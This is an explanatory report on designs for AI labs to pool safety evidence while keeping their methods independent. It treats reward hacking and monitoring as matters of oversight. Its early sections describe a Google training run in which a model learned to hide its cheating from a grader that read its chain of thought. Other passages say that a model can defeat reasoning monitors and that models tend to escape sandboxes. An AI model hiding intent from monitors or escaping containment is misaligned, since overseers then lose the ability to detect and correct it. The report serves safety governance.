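# Designs for pooling safety evidence between AI labs without pooling their methods

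## Why labs might share safety results but not techniques

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each lab trains its models to behave well, builds safeguards around them and tests both. Several proposals would have the labs share the results of this safety work, including accidents and failed tests, while each keeps its own way of making models safe. The proposals respond to two worries: a lab that learns nothing from its rivals is likely to repeat their mistakes, and labs that copy one another's techniques may end up with the same weaknesses.

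### A safeguard that failed at Google

Most leading models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is a useful safeguard because a second model can check it for signs of cheating. Researchers call this cheating reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing the task as intended. OpenAI found that its models often wrote "Let's hack" before subverting a task.

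In October 2026 Google gave an example of how the safeguard can break. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe the company's approach to safety for its new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's safety report on the model covers a small training run that was not part of any production model. The grader (the program that scores the model's work) could accidentally see the chain of thought, so the model was penalized for writing about cheating as well as for cheating. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, hacking-related words became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run whose grader could not see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which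 suggests that the grader's access to the reasoning caused the change. One small run and one comparison are thin evidence, but they agree with OpenAI's finding that models can learn to hide their intent under strong supervision of this kind.

A lab with such a result could tell its rivals more or less of it:

| What the lab passes on | In this case | What a rival must still work out |
|---|---|---|
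| Outcome | In one training run, a model came to hide more of its cheating from the monitor that reads its reasoning | Whether its own models do the same, why, and what to change |
| Test | Find hacks from the solutions, count those with no mention in the reasoning, and compare runs with and without a grader that sees the reasoning | What to change |
| Repair | Keep the chain of thought out of the grader's sight | How to do this in its own training system |

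Safety evidence means findings about how a model or safeguard behaved, such as test results, accidents, near misses and techniques that did not work. A lab's method is how it makes or checks a model's safety, including training techniques, safeguards, monitoring and internal tests. The outcome is evidence and the repair is method, but the test is both, since its result is evidence and its design is part of how Google checks its models. Methodological independence is the degree to which one lab's method can fail without the others' failing for the same reason, and it tends to shrink as labs share more of their tests and repairs.

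The more detail a lab gives about a safety result, the more it reveals about its methods. "A model hid its cheating" reveals little. "A model hid its cheating after the grader saw its reasoning" still describes an outcome, but any competent engineer can infer the fix from it. Makers of self-driving cars have had the same problem. The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which industry interviewees worried that the way a company collected, stored and annotated its crash data would expose key parameters of its machine-learning models. Sandhaus and colleagues proposed tiers, with safety-essential knowledge open to all and design insights kept private, though someone still has to decide which tier each finding belongs in.

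Google published all three items in the table, but it was much less open about other safeguards. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google kept the details of its mitigations vague to protect trade secrets.

### What labs lose by learning alone

The same kind of failure had already happened at Anthropic. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of the episodes of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts. The error affected training on operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons. Nearby footnotes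 mark passages that the company removed to protect intellectual property, so Anthropic, too, disclosed a failure while withholding part of its method.

News of the outcome alone would probably not have prevented this. OpenAI had published its warning by 2025, and Anthropic already had a general policy of not training against chains of thought (CoT), but it seems to have lacked a reliable check that its training code followed the policy. A critical post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, lists two earlier exposures at the company and proposes two checks. In one, a person reads 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that such a sample contains none of them is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about one in 4,000. But one of the earlier errors affected fewer than 0.01% of samples,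 so the inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of drawing even one. The other check is an automatic test in which an engineer alters only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and sees whether the reward changes.

The post estimates that noticing the fault should have taken a few person-hours and building a fairly reliable process a couple of person-weeks, though it labels these figures speculative. A rival that had already built such a check could have saved Anthropic this work by describing the check, which was the useful thing to share for this failure.

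Labs can seldom count on help from each other's safety work, because much of it stays internal or is published late. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, as *On closed-door AI safety research* acknowledges, but it comes from several sources. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Anthropic researchers described themselves as largely free to publish, though teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

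Lack of time may explain most unpublished work. A lab may also have commercial reasons, such as wanting to be known as the only safe one, wanting a head start when regulation tightens, or avoiding the awkward publicity of publishing a problem without a solution. Labs also have good reasons to withhold some work. Nobody should publish a working attack on a released model, and some safety research would also make rivals' models more capable. Whatever the reason, each lab then needs its own team for every line of research. An interviewee in the self-driving study complained of similar duplication in the San Francisco Bay Area, where fleets of test cars "collect the same data over and over."

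### Why a shared technique can be a shared weakness

The case for keeping methods apart starts from the observation that safeguards which look different can fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, took seven techniques for making models act as their developers intend and asked which of seven general conditions would defeat each one. Three techniques that are cheap to add to current training came out almost identical:

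- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model rates them against written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

All three are at risk if a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour, or if judging an answer turns out to be hardly easier than producing one. The only difference Dung and Mai found is that AI systems cannot collude to corrupt ratings that come from people. A lab that replaced its human raters with AI raters would therefore gain almost no independence from a lab that had not. Some other pairs, such as debate (in which two models argue before a human judge) and representation engineering (which adjusts a model's internal activity directly), have mostly different weaknesses. Dung and Mai call these theoretical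 judgements exploratory, and experiments may overturn some of them.

If every lab adopted the same technique, a hidden flaw in it would make their safeguards fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure. Safeguards that always fail together protect no better than one of them alone.

This argument has a gap when it is extended from techniques to companies. Dung and Mai have in mind several layers of protection around the same model, where a second layer can stop what the first lets through. But when a safeguard at Google fails, a different safeguard at Anthropic doesn't protect the people using Google's model. If one lab's failure is enough for a catastrophe, a variety of methods may only add to the ways it could happen. Variety between labs has to help less directly. A lab without the flaw can notice it, test the affected model with tools that don't miss the same problems, and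 offer a working alternative. All of this requires evidence to move between companies, so labs that used separate methods but shared nothing would lose most of the benefit of that variety.

Secrecy alone does not make labs' methods independent. Labs can make the same mistake without needing to copy each other, as Google and Anthropic did when each let a grader see a model's reasoning. Labs also train their models in broadly similar ways, and according to one former OpenAI employee, breakthroughs spread informally. Withholding techniques may increase independence a little by forcing each lab to fund its own safety team, which then understands its own safeguards better. But labs mostly withhold techniques to protect their business, and there is no reason to expect that withholding them for that purpose will keep the labs' methods usefully different.

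### When a repair should go to everyone at once

A simple objection to withholding techniques is that a lab that knows how to fix a dangerous fault should tell the others immediately. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues in a footnote that a world in which all labs can use the same safety techniques is strictly safer than one in which only the most careful lab has them, because the less careful labs go on operating in the meantime. "Strictly" is an overstatement, since it ignores flaws that the technique may itself contain. The objection is still strong, because the danger is known and present while the flaw may not exist. A lab that withheld a working fix for the sake of variety would leave other companies' users exposed to harm it knew how to prevent.

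Publishing a repair is better than withholding it when there is good evidence that it works, when delay is dangerous, and when it removes a fault without making every lab depend on a new shared component. Keeping the chain of thought away from the grader meets these conditions, so Google was right to publish the technique. It takes something out of the training process, and each lab can keep using its own graders, monitors and training data.

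The objection is much weaker for a new training technique that only its inventor has tested. In the Google run, for example, the model wrote about hacking 61% less often. If Google had measured only that, the penalty would have appeared to reduce cheating, and rivals who adopted it on Google's recommendation would have trained models that cheated more and admitted it less. Only a test of the solutions themselves could reveal the problem. A lab that shares such a technique should therefore share that test too, and the recipients should try to make the technique fail before they rely on it.

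Google has urged the rest of the industry to keep models' reasoning transparent. If every lab did so and relied mainly on reading that reasoning for safety, a model that could hide its thoughts despite this could get past all of their monitors. thezvi notes that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. Labs can all keep reasoning transparent and still differ in their other safeguards.

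### Who would do the sharing, and how

The frontier labs most involved so far are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, with Microsoft in 2023. The three labs now also use it to exchange information on attempts to copy their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes its mandate as building a trusted channel between industry, civil society and government, and its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine models, in some cases before release. Evaluators independent of the developers, such as the non-profit METR, assess models and safety claims.

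*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan another body, modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. It would have no government oversight, and the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

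Five designs for sharing come up below, after the question of how to tell whether labs' methods are staying independent:

1. Sharing agreements, in which labs settle in advance what they will pass on and what the recipients may do with it.
2. Incident and near-miss reporting, which includes the choice of what to tell the other labs afterwards.
3. Go-betweens: a government institute or outside evaluator receives confidential evidence from several labs and passes on only part of it.
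4. Registries of safety techniques that failed.
5. Cross-testing, in which one lab runs its own safety tests on a rival's model. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025, and in September 2026 they were negotiating a binding agreement to do it again, as Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported.

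## How to tell whether a design keeps the labs' methods independent

A sharing arrangement can change both how often each lab's method fails and how often the labs fail for the same reason. One may improve while the other gets worse, so anyone judging a design has to estimate both effects and decide how much each matters.

### A model with two numbers

Reliability engineers often describe common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. Its parameters here are p, the probability that a lab's method fails badly in some period, such as a year, and β, the share of those failures that hit every lab at once. Failures caused by a flaw in a technique that all the labs use count toward β, while those caused by a bug in one lab's own training code count toward the remaining 1 − β.

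Three labs can all fail in the same year in two ways. A common cause may strike, which has probability βp, or each lab may happen to fail for reasons of its own, which has probability ((1 − β)p)³. Adding these gives

P(all three fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

The sum is approximate because it double-counts the rare case in which both things happen. The inputs in the following table are invented to show how the model works.

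| Invented case | p | β | All three labs fail | At least one lab fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.25 |
| Sharing, with methods as different as before | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| Sharing, with methods more alike | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.11 |

Even a small β, the share of each lab's failures that come from a cause common to all the labs, makes it much more likely that they all fail together. If three labs each fail with probability 0.10 and their failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.10³, or 0.001. With a β of 0.1, that is about eleven times as likely.

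Sharing halves p in this example. If β stays the same, the chance of total failure also halves, to 0.005. If β rises to 0.3, total failure becomes more likely than without sharing. The chance is the same with or without sharing if β rises to about 0.21.

Nearly all of the total comes from the term βp, so, as a rule of thumb, sharing makes total failure less likely if it divides p by more than it multiplies β. Sharing is therefore less risky for labs that are already alike, because their β has less room to rise. If β started at 0.5, it could at most double, and halving p would offset even that.

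### Whether harm takes one failure or three

The conclusion changes if a single failure is enough to cause the harm. The chance that at least one lab fails is 1 − (1 − βp)(1 − (1 − β)p)³. In the example, it falls from about 0.25 to 0.11 even though β rises to 0.3. With p held fixed, raising β lowers this chance slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11. The average number of labs that fail is about 3p whatever β is, so a higher β means that about the same number of failures occur in fewer events, with more labs failing together.

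A single model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or that escapes its developer's control, could do great damage however safe the other labs' models are. For harms like these, sharing is worthwhile whenever it makes each lab more reliable, and similarity between the labs is only a minor drawback.

If every lab's method fails, no lab has a working one to offer the others, and the flaw may go unnoticed for much longer.

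Most arrangements have to guard against both. In the example, sharing that raises β to 0.3 cuts the chance of at least one failure by about 0.139 and adds about 0.0043 to the chance of total failure. The first figure is about 32 times the second, so sharing is harmful on balance only if a total failure adds more than 32 times the harm of an ordinary one. It could easily add that much if the failure is a permanent loss of control over AI systems, but probably not if it is a chatbot giving bad medical advice. Whoever sets up an arrangement should decide early how much weight to give total failure, because people with the same data can reach opposite conclusions if they weight it differently.

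The model is crude. All labs have the same p, and a common cause affects either every lab or none, whereas a real flaw might affect only two of the three. The model is good enough for comparing designs, but not for predicting accidents.

### Programs written apart that failed together

β is not necessarily small when labs work separately. To make critical programs safer, software engineers once proposed having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. They assumed that versions written separately would fail independently, which would make the expected gain largest. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

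In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever a program crashed or its output differed from that of a heavily tested reference version.

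Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent (a figure that follows from the study's test statistic). On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. About a fifth of all failures occurred on an input where another program also failed.

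The shared faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis all involved programmers from both universities, so distance did not prevent them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and tests catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the faults that remain are disproportionately shared. Both explanations would apply even to AI labs that have never exchanged a document.

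Knight and Leveson acknowledged most of their experiment's limits. The programmers were students, the programs had at most about a thousand lines, and there was only one problem. They concluded that calculations based on independence overstate the benefit of using multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the approach attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described it inaccurately.

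The main result held up forty years later with AI programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents built on 23 models from several companies, in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the same kind of entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. These correlated failures reduced the value of variety, but voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. This fits the earlier finding by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, that there was clear evidence of some gain from diverse programs but no agreement about its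 size.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought none of the shared faults they found came from ambiguity. If Ron and colleagues are right, a document that every lab works from, such as a common definition of unsafe behaviour, can cause the same failures across labs even when they exchange nothing else.

A mathematical result by Eckhardt and Lee explains why separate work is not enough. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, restate it as follows. Let θ be the chance that a separately written program fails on a particular input. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies, and the chance that two programs both fail on a random input is

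P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

The first term is how often both labs would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance can only add to it. If two labs each fail in 10% of situations and all situations are equally hard, both fail in 1% of them. If instead neither lab ever fails in half the situations and each has a 20% chance of failing in any of the others, both fail in 2% overall, even though neither has copied anything.

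Littlewood and Miller extended the result to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that cases that are hard for one team may be easy for another. If the two labs in the example had trouble in opposite halves of the situations, they would never fail together, which is better than independence. Keeping labs apart cannot achieve this, but sharing might. A lab that learned in which situations a rival's method had failed could choose a method that handles them, and β would fall.

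Popov and Littlewood also warn that testing can make each program more reliable but the programs less diverse. In back-to-back testing, for example, engineers run several versions on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. Faults that make every version fail in the same way produce no disagreement, so they remain. Labs that compare safety results face the same trade-off between p and β.

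### How alike AI models' errors already are

Nobody can measure β for catastrophic failures at frontier labs by waiting for them to happen. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail, because the failures are too rare. The best substitute with plenty of data is the ordinary mistakes AI models make.

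*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Looking only at these joint errors keeps two good models from seeming alike just because both are usually right. On Helm, a public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Pairs of models agreed on 60% of their joint errors, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% at random.

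Whether two models came from the same company made surprisingly little difference to how often they agreed. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed about two percentage points more often on Helm, and about seven on HuggingFace, than models from different companies. More accurate models agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. In one odd case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

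In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reported a similar trend across 130 models, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match on 91%, they have half of the possible extra agreement and score 0.5. Their full measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes each model's confidence into account. Among models of similar accuracy from different developers, the score rose with capability, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

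This matters for safety because labs use models to grade and monitor other models. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A lab that uses a rival's model for a second opinion may therefore get a less independent one than it expects.

Errors are even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) uses such correlations to calculate how many independent forecasters a group is worth, and finds that ten copies of the same model are worth about 1.4. By the same formula, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), three forecasters whose errors have a correlation ρ of 0.78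 are worth about 1.2. These correlations probably exaggerate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, even those with nothing in common.

Much the same objection applies to the exam questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both leaderboards (Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim's study). Once the analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had looked at difficulty in a different way and found it made only a slight difference.

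Jo and colleagues then showed that their own correction can hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the similarity between them seemed to vanish, because the correction attributed the errors they all shared to hard questions. The similarity reappeared as they added models from other developers. They could not determine how much real dependence there is among the Helm models, most of which come from large companies with similar ways of working. In the more varied HuggingFace group, they found clusters that matched the models' origins.

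If three labs' safeguards all miss the same attack, it hardly matters to the people exposed to the failure whether the safeguards were too similar or the attack was hard. Difficulty is also a common cause of failure. But an auditor who wants to know whether sharing has made the labs more alike has to separate the two, because the hard attacks were already hard before the labs began sharing.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), the newest evidence, describes a practical method for an auditor. Tieman and Markou compared the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts by compressing them. If two texts share patterns, a compression program needs less space for them together than separately. Tieman and Markou also compressed scrambled copies of the answers to remove similarities that come only from using the same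 characters equally often.

Pairs of models with fewer patterns in common were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where zero means the models fail together no more often than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Sorting the pairs by how close their answers were in meaning gave nearly equal averages, 0.141 and 0.139. The relationship is weak (a partial rank correlation of −0.22), and it does not show that making models more different would make them fail separately. The correction for chance also uses each model's overall error rate, so some of the effect of question difficulty may remain. But the relationship has the same direction on all ten benchmarks, and the comparison needs only the models' ordinary answers, which a lab can supply without revealing anything about its methods.

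### Why similar errors are only indirect evidence

Models from different labs can make the same mistakes even if the labs use different safety methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests three possible reasons for the correlations it reports: overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback, and similar architecture. Of these, only training from human feedback is clearly part of how a lab makes a model safe.

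Two labs whose models answer exam questions quite differently could still run identical monitoring software with the same blind spot. No comparison of benchmark answers would have revealed the fault that exposed Claude's reasoning to Anthropic's reward code.

Tests of safety itself give more direct evidence, and the results are mixed. *DeepSight* (2026) compares 14 models on nine kinds of frontier risk, including strategic misrepresentation, and no model comes first on more than two of them. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines how readily models take up dangerous capabilities, also describes many weaknesses that vary from model to model. Yet nearly all the models were prone to a few of the same behaviours, such as breaking out of an isolated software environment or dominating other AI agents, possibly because the labs had not explicitly trained them to refuse. If so, these shared weaknesses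 have a common cause even though no lab copied another.

Techniques with different names are not necessarily independent either. Researchers proposed unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Goel and colleagues cite later work which found that the two have similar effects on a model's behaviour. They suggest measuring how similar models are after each treatment to see whether separate lines of research offer separate protection.

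An auditor therefore needs to know both what the labs do and which safety tests their systems fail. To record what the labs do, the auditor could adapt the table Dung and Mai made for alignment techniques, with one row for each lab's main safeguards and one column for each condition that might defeat them. Conditions that defeat every lab's safeguards are candidates for β. The auditor should run the safety tests on the labs' complete systems, with monitors and other safeguards switched on, because the model is only part of each lab's method.

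### Five leak paths to check

To look for common causes of failure, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that are likely to fail for the same reason, usually because they are alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For AI labs, the equivalent is to ask how evidence from one lab could make the others' methods more like its own. Each way this can happen is a leak path, and each of the following leaves traces that an auditor could look for.

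1. **Shared artefacts.** A dataset of attacks, a grading model or a piece of monitoring code is part of a method, even if a lab hands it over as evidence. Any gap in it can become a gap in every safeguard built on it. Before sharing begins, the auditor lists the main components of each lab's safeguards and where they came from. Afterwards, the auditor counts how many labs depend on the same component, and asks them to rebuild a small test version of a safeguard without it. If failures that the labs had in common then separate, the component was probably causing them.

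2. **Shared tests that everyone trains towards.** A test becomes a target once labs adjust their training to pass it, and they may all neglect the same dangers outside it. The auditor needs a second, private test of the same risk, and records each lab's scores on both. If scores later rise on the shared test and stay flat on the private one, the labs are learning the test. The auditor should also check whether the labs' remaining failures on the private test overlap more than before. (The chapter on cross-testing returns to tests that miss the same things.)

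3. **Copied repairs.** The repairs to watch are new filters or training techniques that every lab installs, rather than those that merely remove a fault. Each lab could write down how it would fix a problem, and lodge this with the auditor, before it learns what the others did. The auditor then compares these plans with the repairs that the labs actually make. If three different plans end in one repair, sharing has replaced the variety that the labs would otherwise have had.

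4. **People who see inside several labs.** Outside evaluators, officials and staff who change employer can carry ideas that no document records. A baseline would show who has access to more than one lab's methods, in how much detail, and what each lab already planned to change. Afterwards the auditor looks for similar changes soon after the same person's visits, and for advice that the person has given to several labs in nearly the same words. Such advice may be good, and may lower p, but it also gives one person's blind spots a way into every lab.

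5. **Abandonment after one lab's failure.** If one lab reports that a technique did not work, the others may drop it and crowd into the same remaining approaches, even though the fault may have lain in how that lab used it. The auditor records how many labs are working on each line of research, and with how many people, before and after such a report. A line that several labs leave within a few months, without having tested it themselves, is a warning sign.

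The first three paths involve things labs can log automatically. The traces people leave are harder to interpret, because labs also hire from one another, read the same papers and meet at the same conferences. An auditor can rarely prove where an idea came from, so they should treat similar timing as a reason to ask questions.

### Comparing before with after

A rise in similarity after sharing begins does not prove that sharing caused it. Kim's and Goel's results suggest that models grow more alike as they become more capable, so an auditor would probably see some convergence even without sharing. If sharing does contribute, labs that share evidence about cyberattacks but not about models that deceive their users should see their failures converge faster on cyberattacks. An auditor can also compare these labs with labs outside the arrangement, though labs that refuse to join may differ in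 other ways.

Following Jo and colleagues' advice for studies of this kind, the auditor should choose a varied set of models and tests, decide beforehand how much agreement to attribute to difficulty or general ability, and check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. The set must also stay the same. If the "before" figures come from three similar models and the "after" figures from ten varied ones, measured similarity could rise without any change at the labs. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, so their baseline is already somewhat late, and the auditor would have to reconstruct part of it from old models and internal records.

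A test of ordinary size can show that the labs' methods are converging, but it takes a much larger one to show whether total failure, where every lab fails the same scenario, has become more likely. Suppose an auditor runs the same 1,000 safety scenarios on three labs' systems before and after pooling, with results that match the invented table above. At first each lab fails 100 scenarios, and all three fail the same 11. Later each lab fails 50, and all three fail the same 15. The share of each lab's failures common to all three has risen from 11% to 30%, which is unlikely to be chance. The rise from 11 total failures to 15 could easily be chance. The auditor would need something like 10,000 scenarios to confirm that rise, and more if many of them were variations on the same idea.

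## Agreeing what may be shared and how it may be used

A sharing agreement settles in advance what labs will tell one another and what the recipients may do with it. The main working example is the one that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. They have not published it, but the Forum has described its main terms in enough detail for readers to look for ways a lab's methods could leak.

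### The Forum's categories and permitted uses

The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data);
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work;
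- capabilities of concern, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The six participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, also sets out nine permitted uses. The last column of the table below gives the most likely way each use could make the labs' methods more alike.

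| Permitted use | What a recipient may do | Likeliest leak path |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection | Recognise attackers and their tools | Shared artefacts, if labs pass on detection rules |
| Safe development | Adjust training, including by generating synthetic data for fine-tuning | Shared artefacts, copied repairs |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures for specific threats | Copied repairs |
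| Model evaluations | Build benchmarks and red-teaming exercises | Shared tests |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks | Copied repairs |
| Safety research | Study safety problems and ways to evaluate models | Abandonment of a line of research |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures | Copied repairs |
| Monitoring | Improve systems that detect misuse or odd behaviour | Shared artefacts |
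| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix gaps in its own systems | Shared tests |

Synthetic data shows the problem most clearly. Suppose one lab shares 500 jailbreaks. Every other lab uses a model to write 100 variations of each one, then fine-tunes (trains further) its own model to refuse all 50,000. Each recipient becomes better protected against the original attacks, so p, the chance that its method fails, goes down. But all the models have learned from one lab's idea of what a jailbreak looks like. If none of the original jailbreaks spread an attack over several conversations, few of the variations will do so.

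Members are allowed to use the shared jailbreaks for both training and evaluation. A lab that trains on them and then tests on variations of them will get a good score even if its model is no safer against other attacks, and it might not notice the problem. The Forum could split each collection at random and let members train on only one half. Testing on the other half would show whether a model had merely memorised the first, but both halves would have the same gaps. A lab needs attacks from another source to find those gaps.

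So companies share parts of their methods as well as outcomes under the agreement. Some of the information it covers carries little risk of revealing methods. A warning that a particular group is trying to steal model weights, for example, describes the attacker and not the sender's safeguards. The Forum also brings together the teams that build each company's defences. This makes the exchange more useful, but methods can then leak through conversation, because engineers who meet regularly are likely to discuss what they plan to try next, whatever the agreement permits.

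### What the members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which are requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The guidance comes with evaluation datasets.

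Sharing guidance probably makes the labs more alike than sharing jailbreaks does. If every member adopts the guidance and its datasets, they will all draw the line between legitimate and dangerous virology questions in the same place, and their tests will confirm that the line is right. Sharing guidance may still be worthwhile, because someone refused by one model can ask another. The public is therefore only as well protected as the least careful lab allows, and that is the lab shared guidance mainly helps.

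The labs' exchange about attempts to copy their models has a more commercial purpose. Hindustan Times reported in April 2026 that it concerns adversarial distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model to imitate them. OpenAI confirmed that it took part in the exchange, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment. The labs have a safety reason to stop adversarial distillation, since copies may lack the original's safeguards, but US officials also estimate that it costs Silicon Valley labs billions of dollars a year in profit.

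Distillation arguably fits the agreement's category of threats because it breaks the labs' terms of access. But it isn't among the Forum's published examples, and it is unclear whether the three labs relied on the 2025 agreement or on a separate one. Lists of suspicious accounts and query patterns reveal little about how a lab makes its models safe, so the larger concern is that a category written for safety can be read broadly enough to cover the members' business interests.

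### Whether the scope is narrow enough, or too narrow

The Forum defends the narrow scope on practical grounds. It argues that if the mandate is vague, companies receive a flood of reports with no clear use, while important information misses the people who need it because nobody is assigned to receive it. Members also hold back if they fear that sharing will expose them to a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. For the same reason, the Forum warns against letting participation trigger a legal duty to report, and it prefers voluntary channels for most near misses. These concerns are reasonable because any member of a voluntary scheme can quietly stop contributing.

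But the agreement is narrow only in the subjects it covers. The nine permitted uses cover most of what a safety team does, so information that qualifies can influence almost any part of a recipient's method.

The subjects the agreement covers may be too narrow to include some of the most useful evidence. For example, an error at Anthropic gave its reward code access to its models' reasoning without any outside attack. The error could come under the first category because it was a weakness that might compromise safety. But all the Forum's examples in that category involve attempts to get past safeguards or corrupt a model, so a lab that wanted to keep an embarrassing mistake to itself could plausibly decide that the agreement did not cover it.

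The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check how members have settled such questions or what effects the agreement has had. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and reports "concrete safety and security improvements" across its members. It does not describe any particular improvement or say how many items were shared, and one or two companies might have supplied nearly all of them.

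The members have good reason to keep a collection of working jailbreaks secret, but not the contract. They could publish its terms without helping an attacker, along with yearly counts of the items shared in each category and of those that led a recipient to change something. They could also give an auditor the records needed to compare their methods before and after the agreement. Until they do, the agreement may well be lowering p, but outsiders cannot tell how it affects β, the share of failures common to all the labs.

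### How antitrust law limits the exchange

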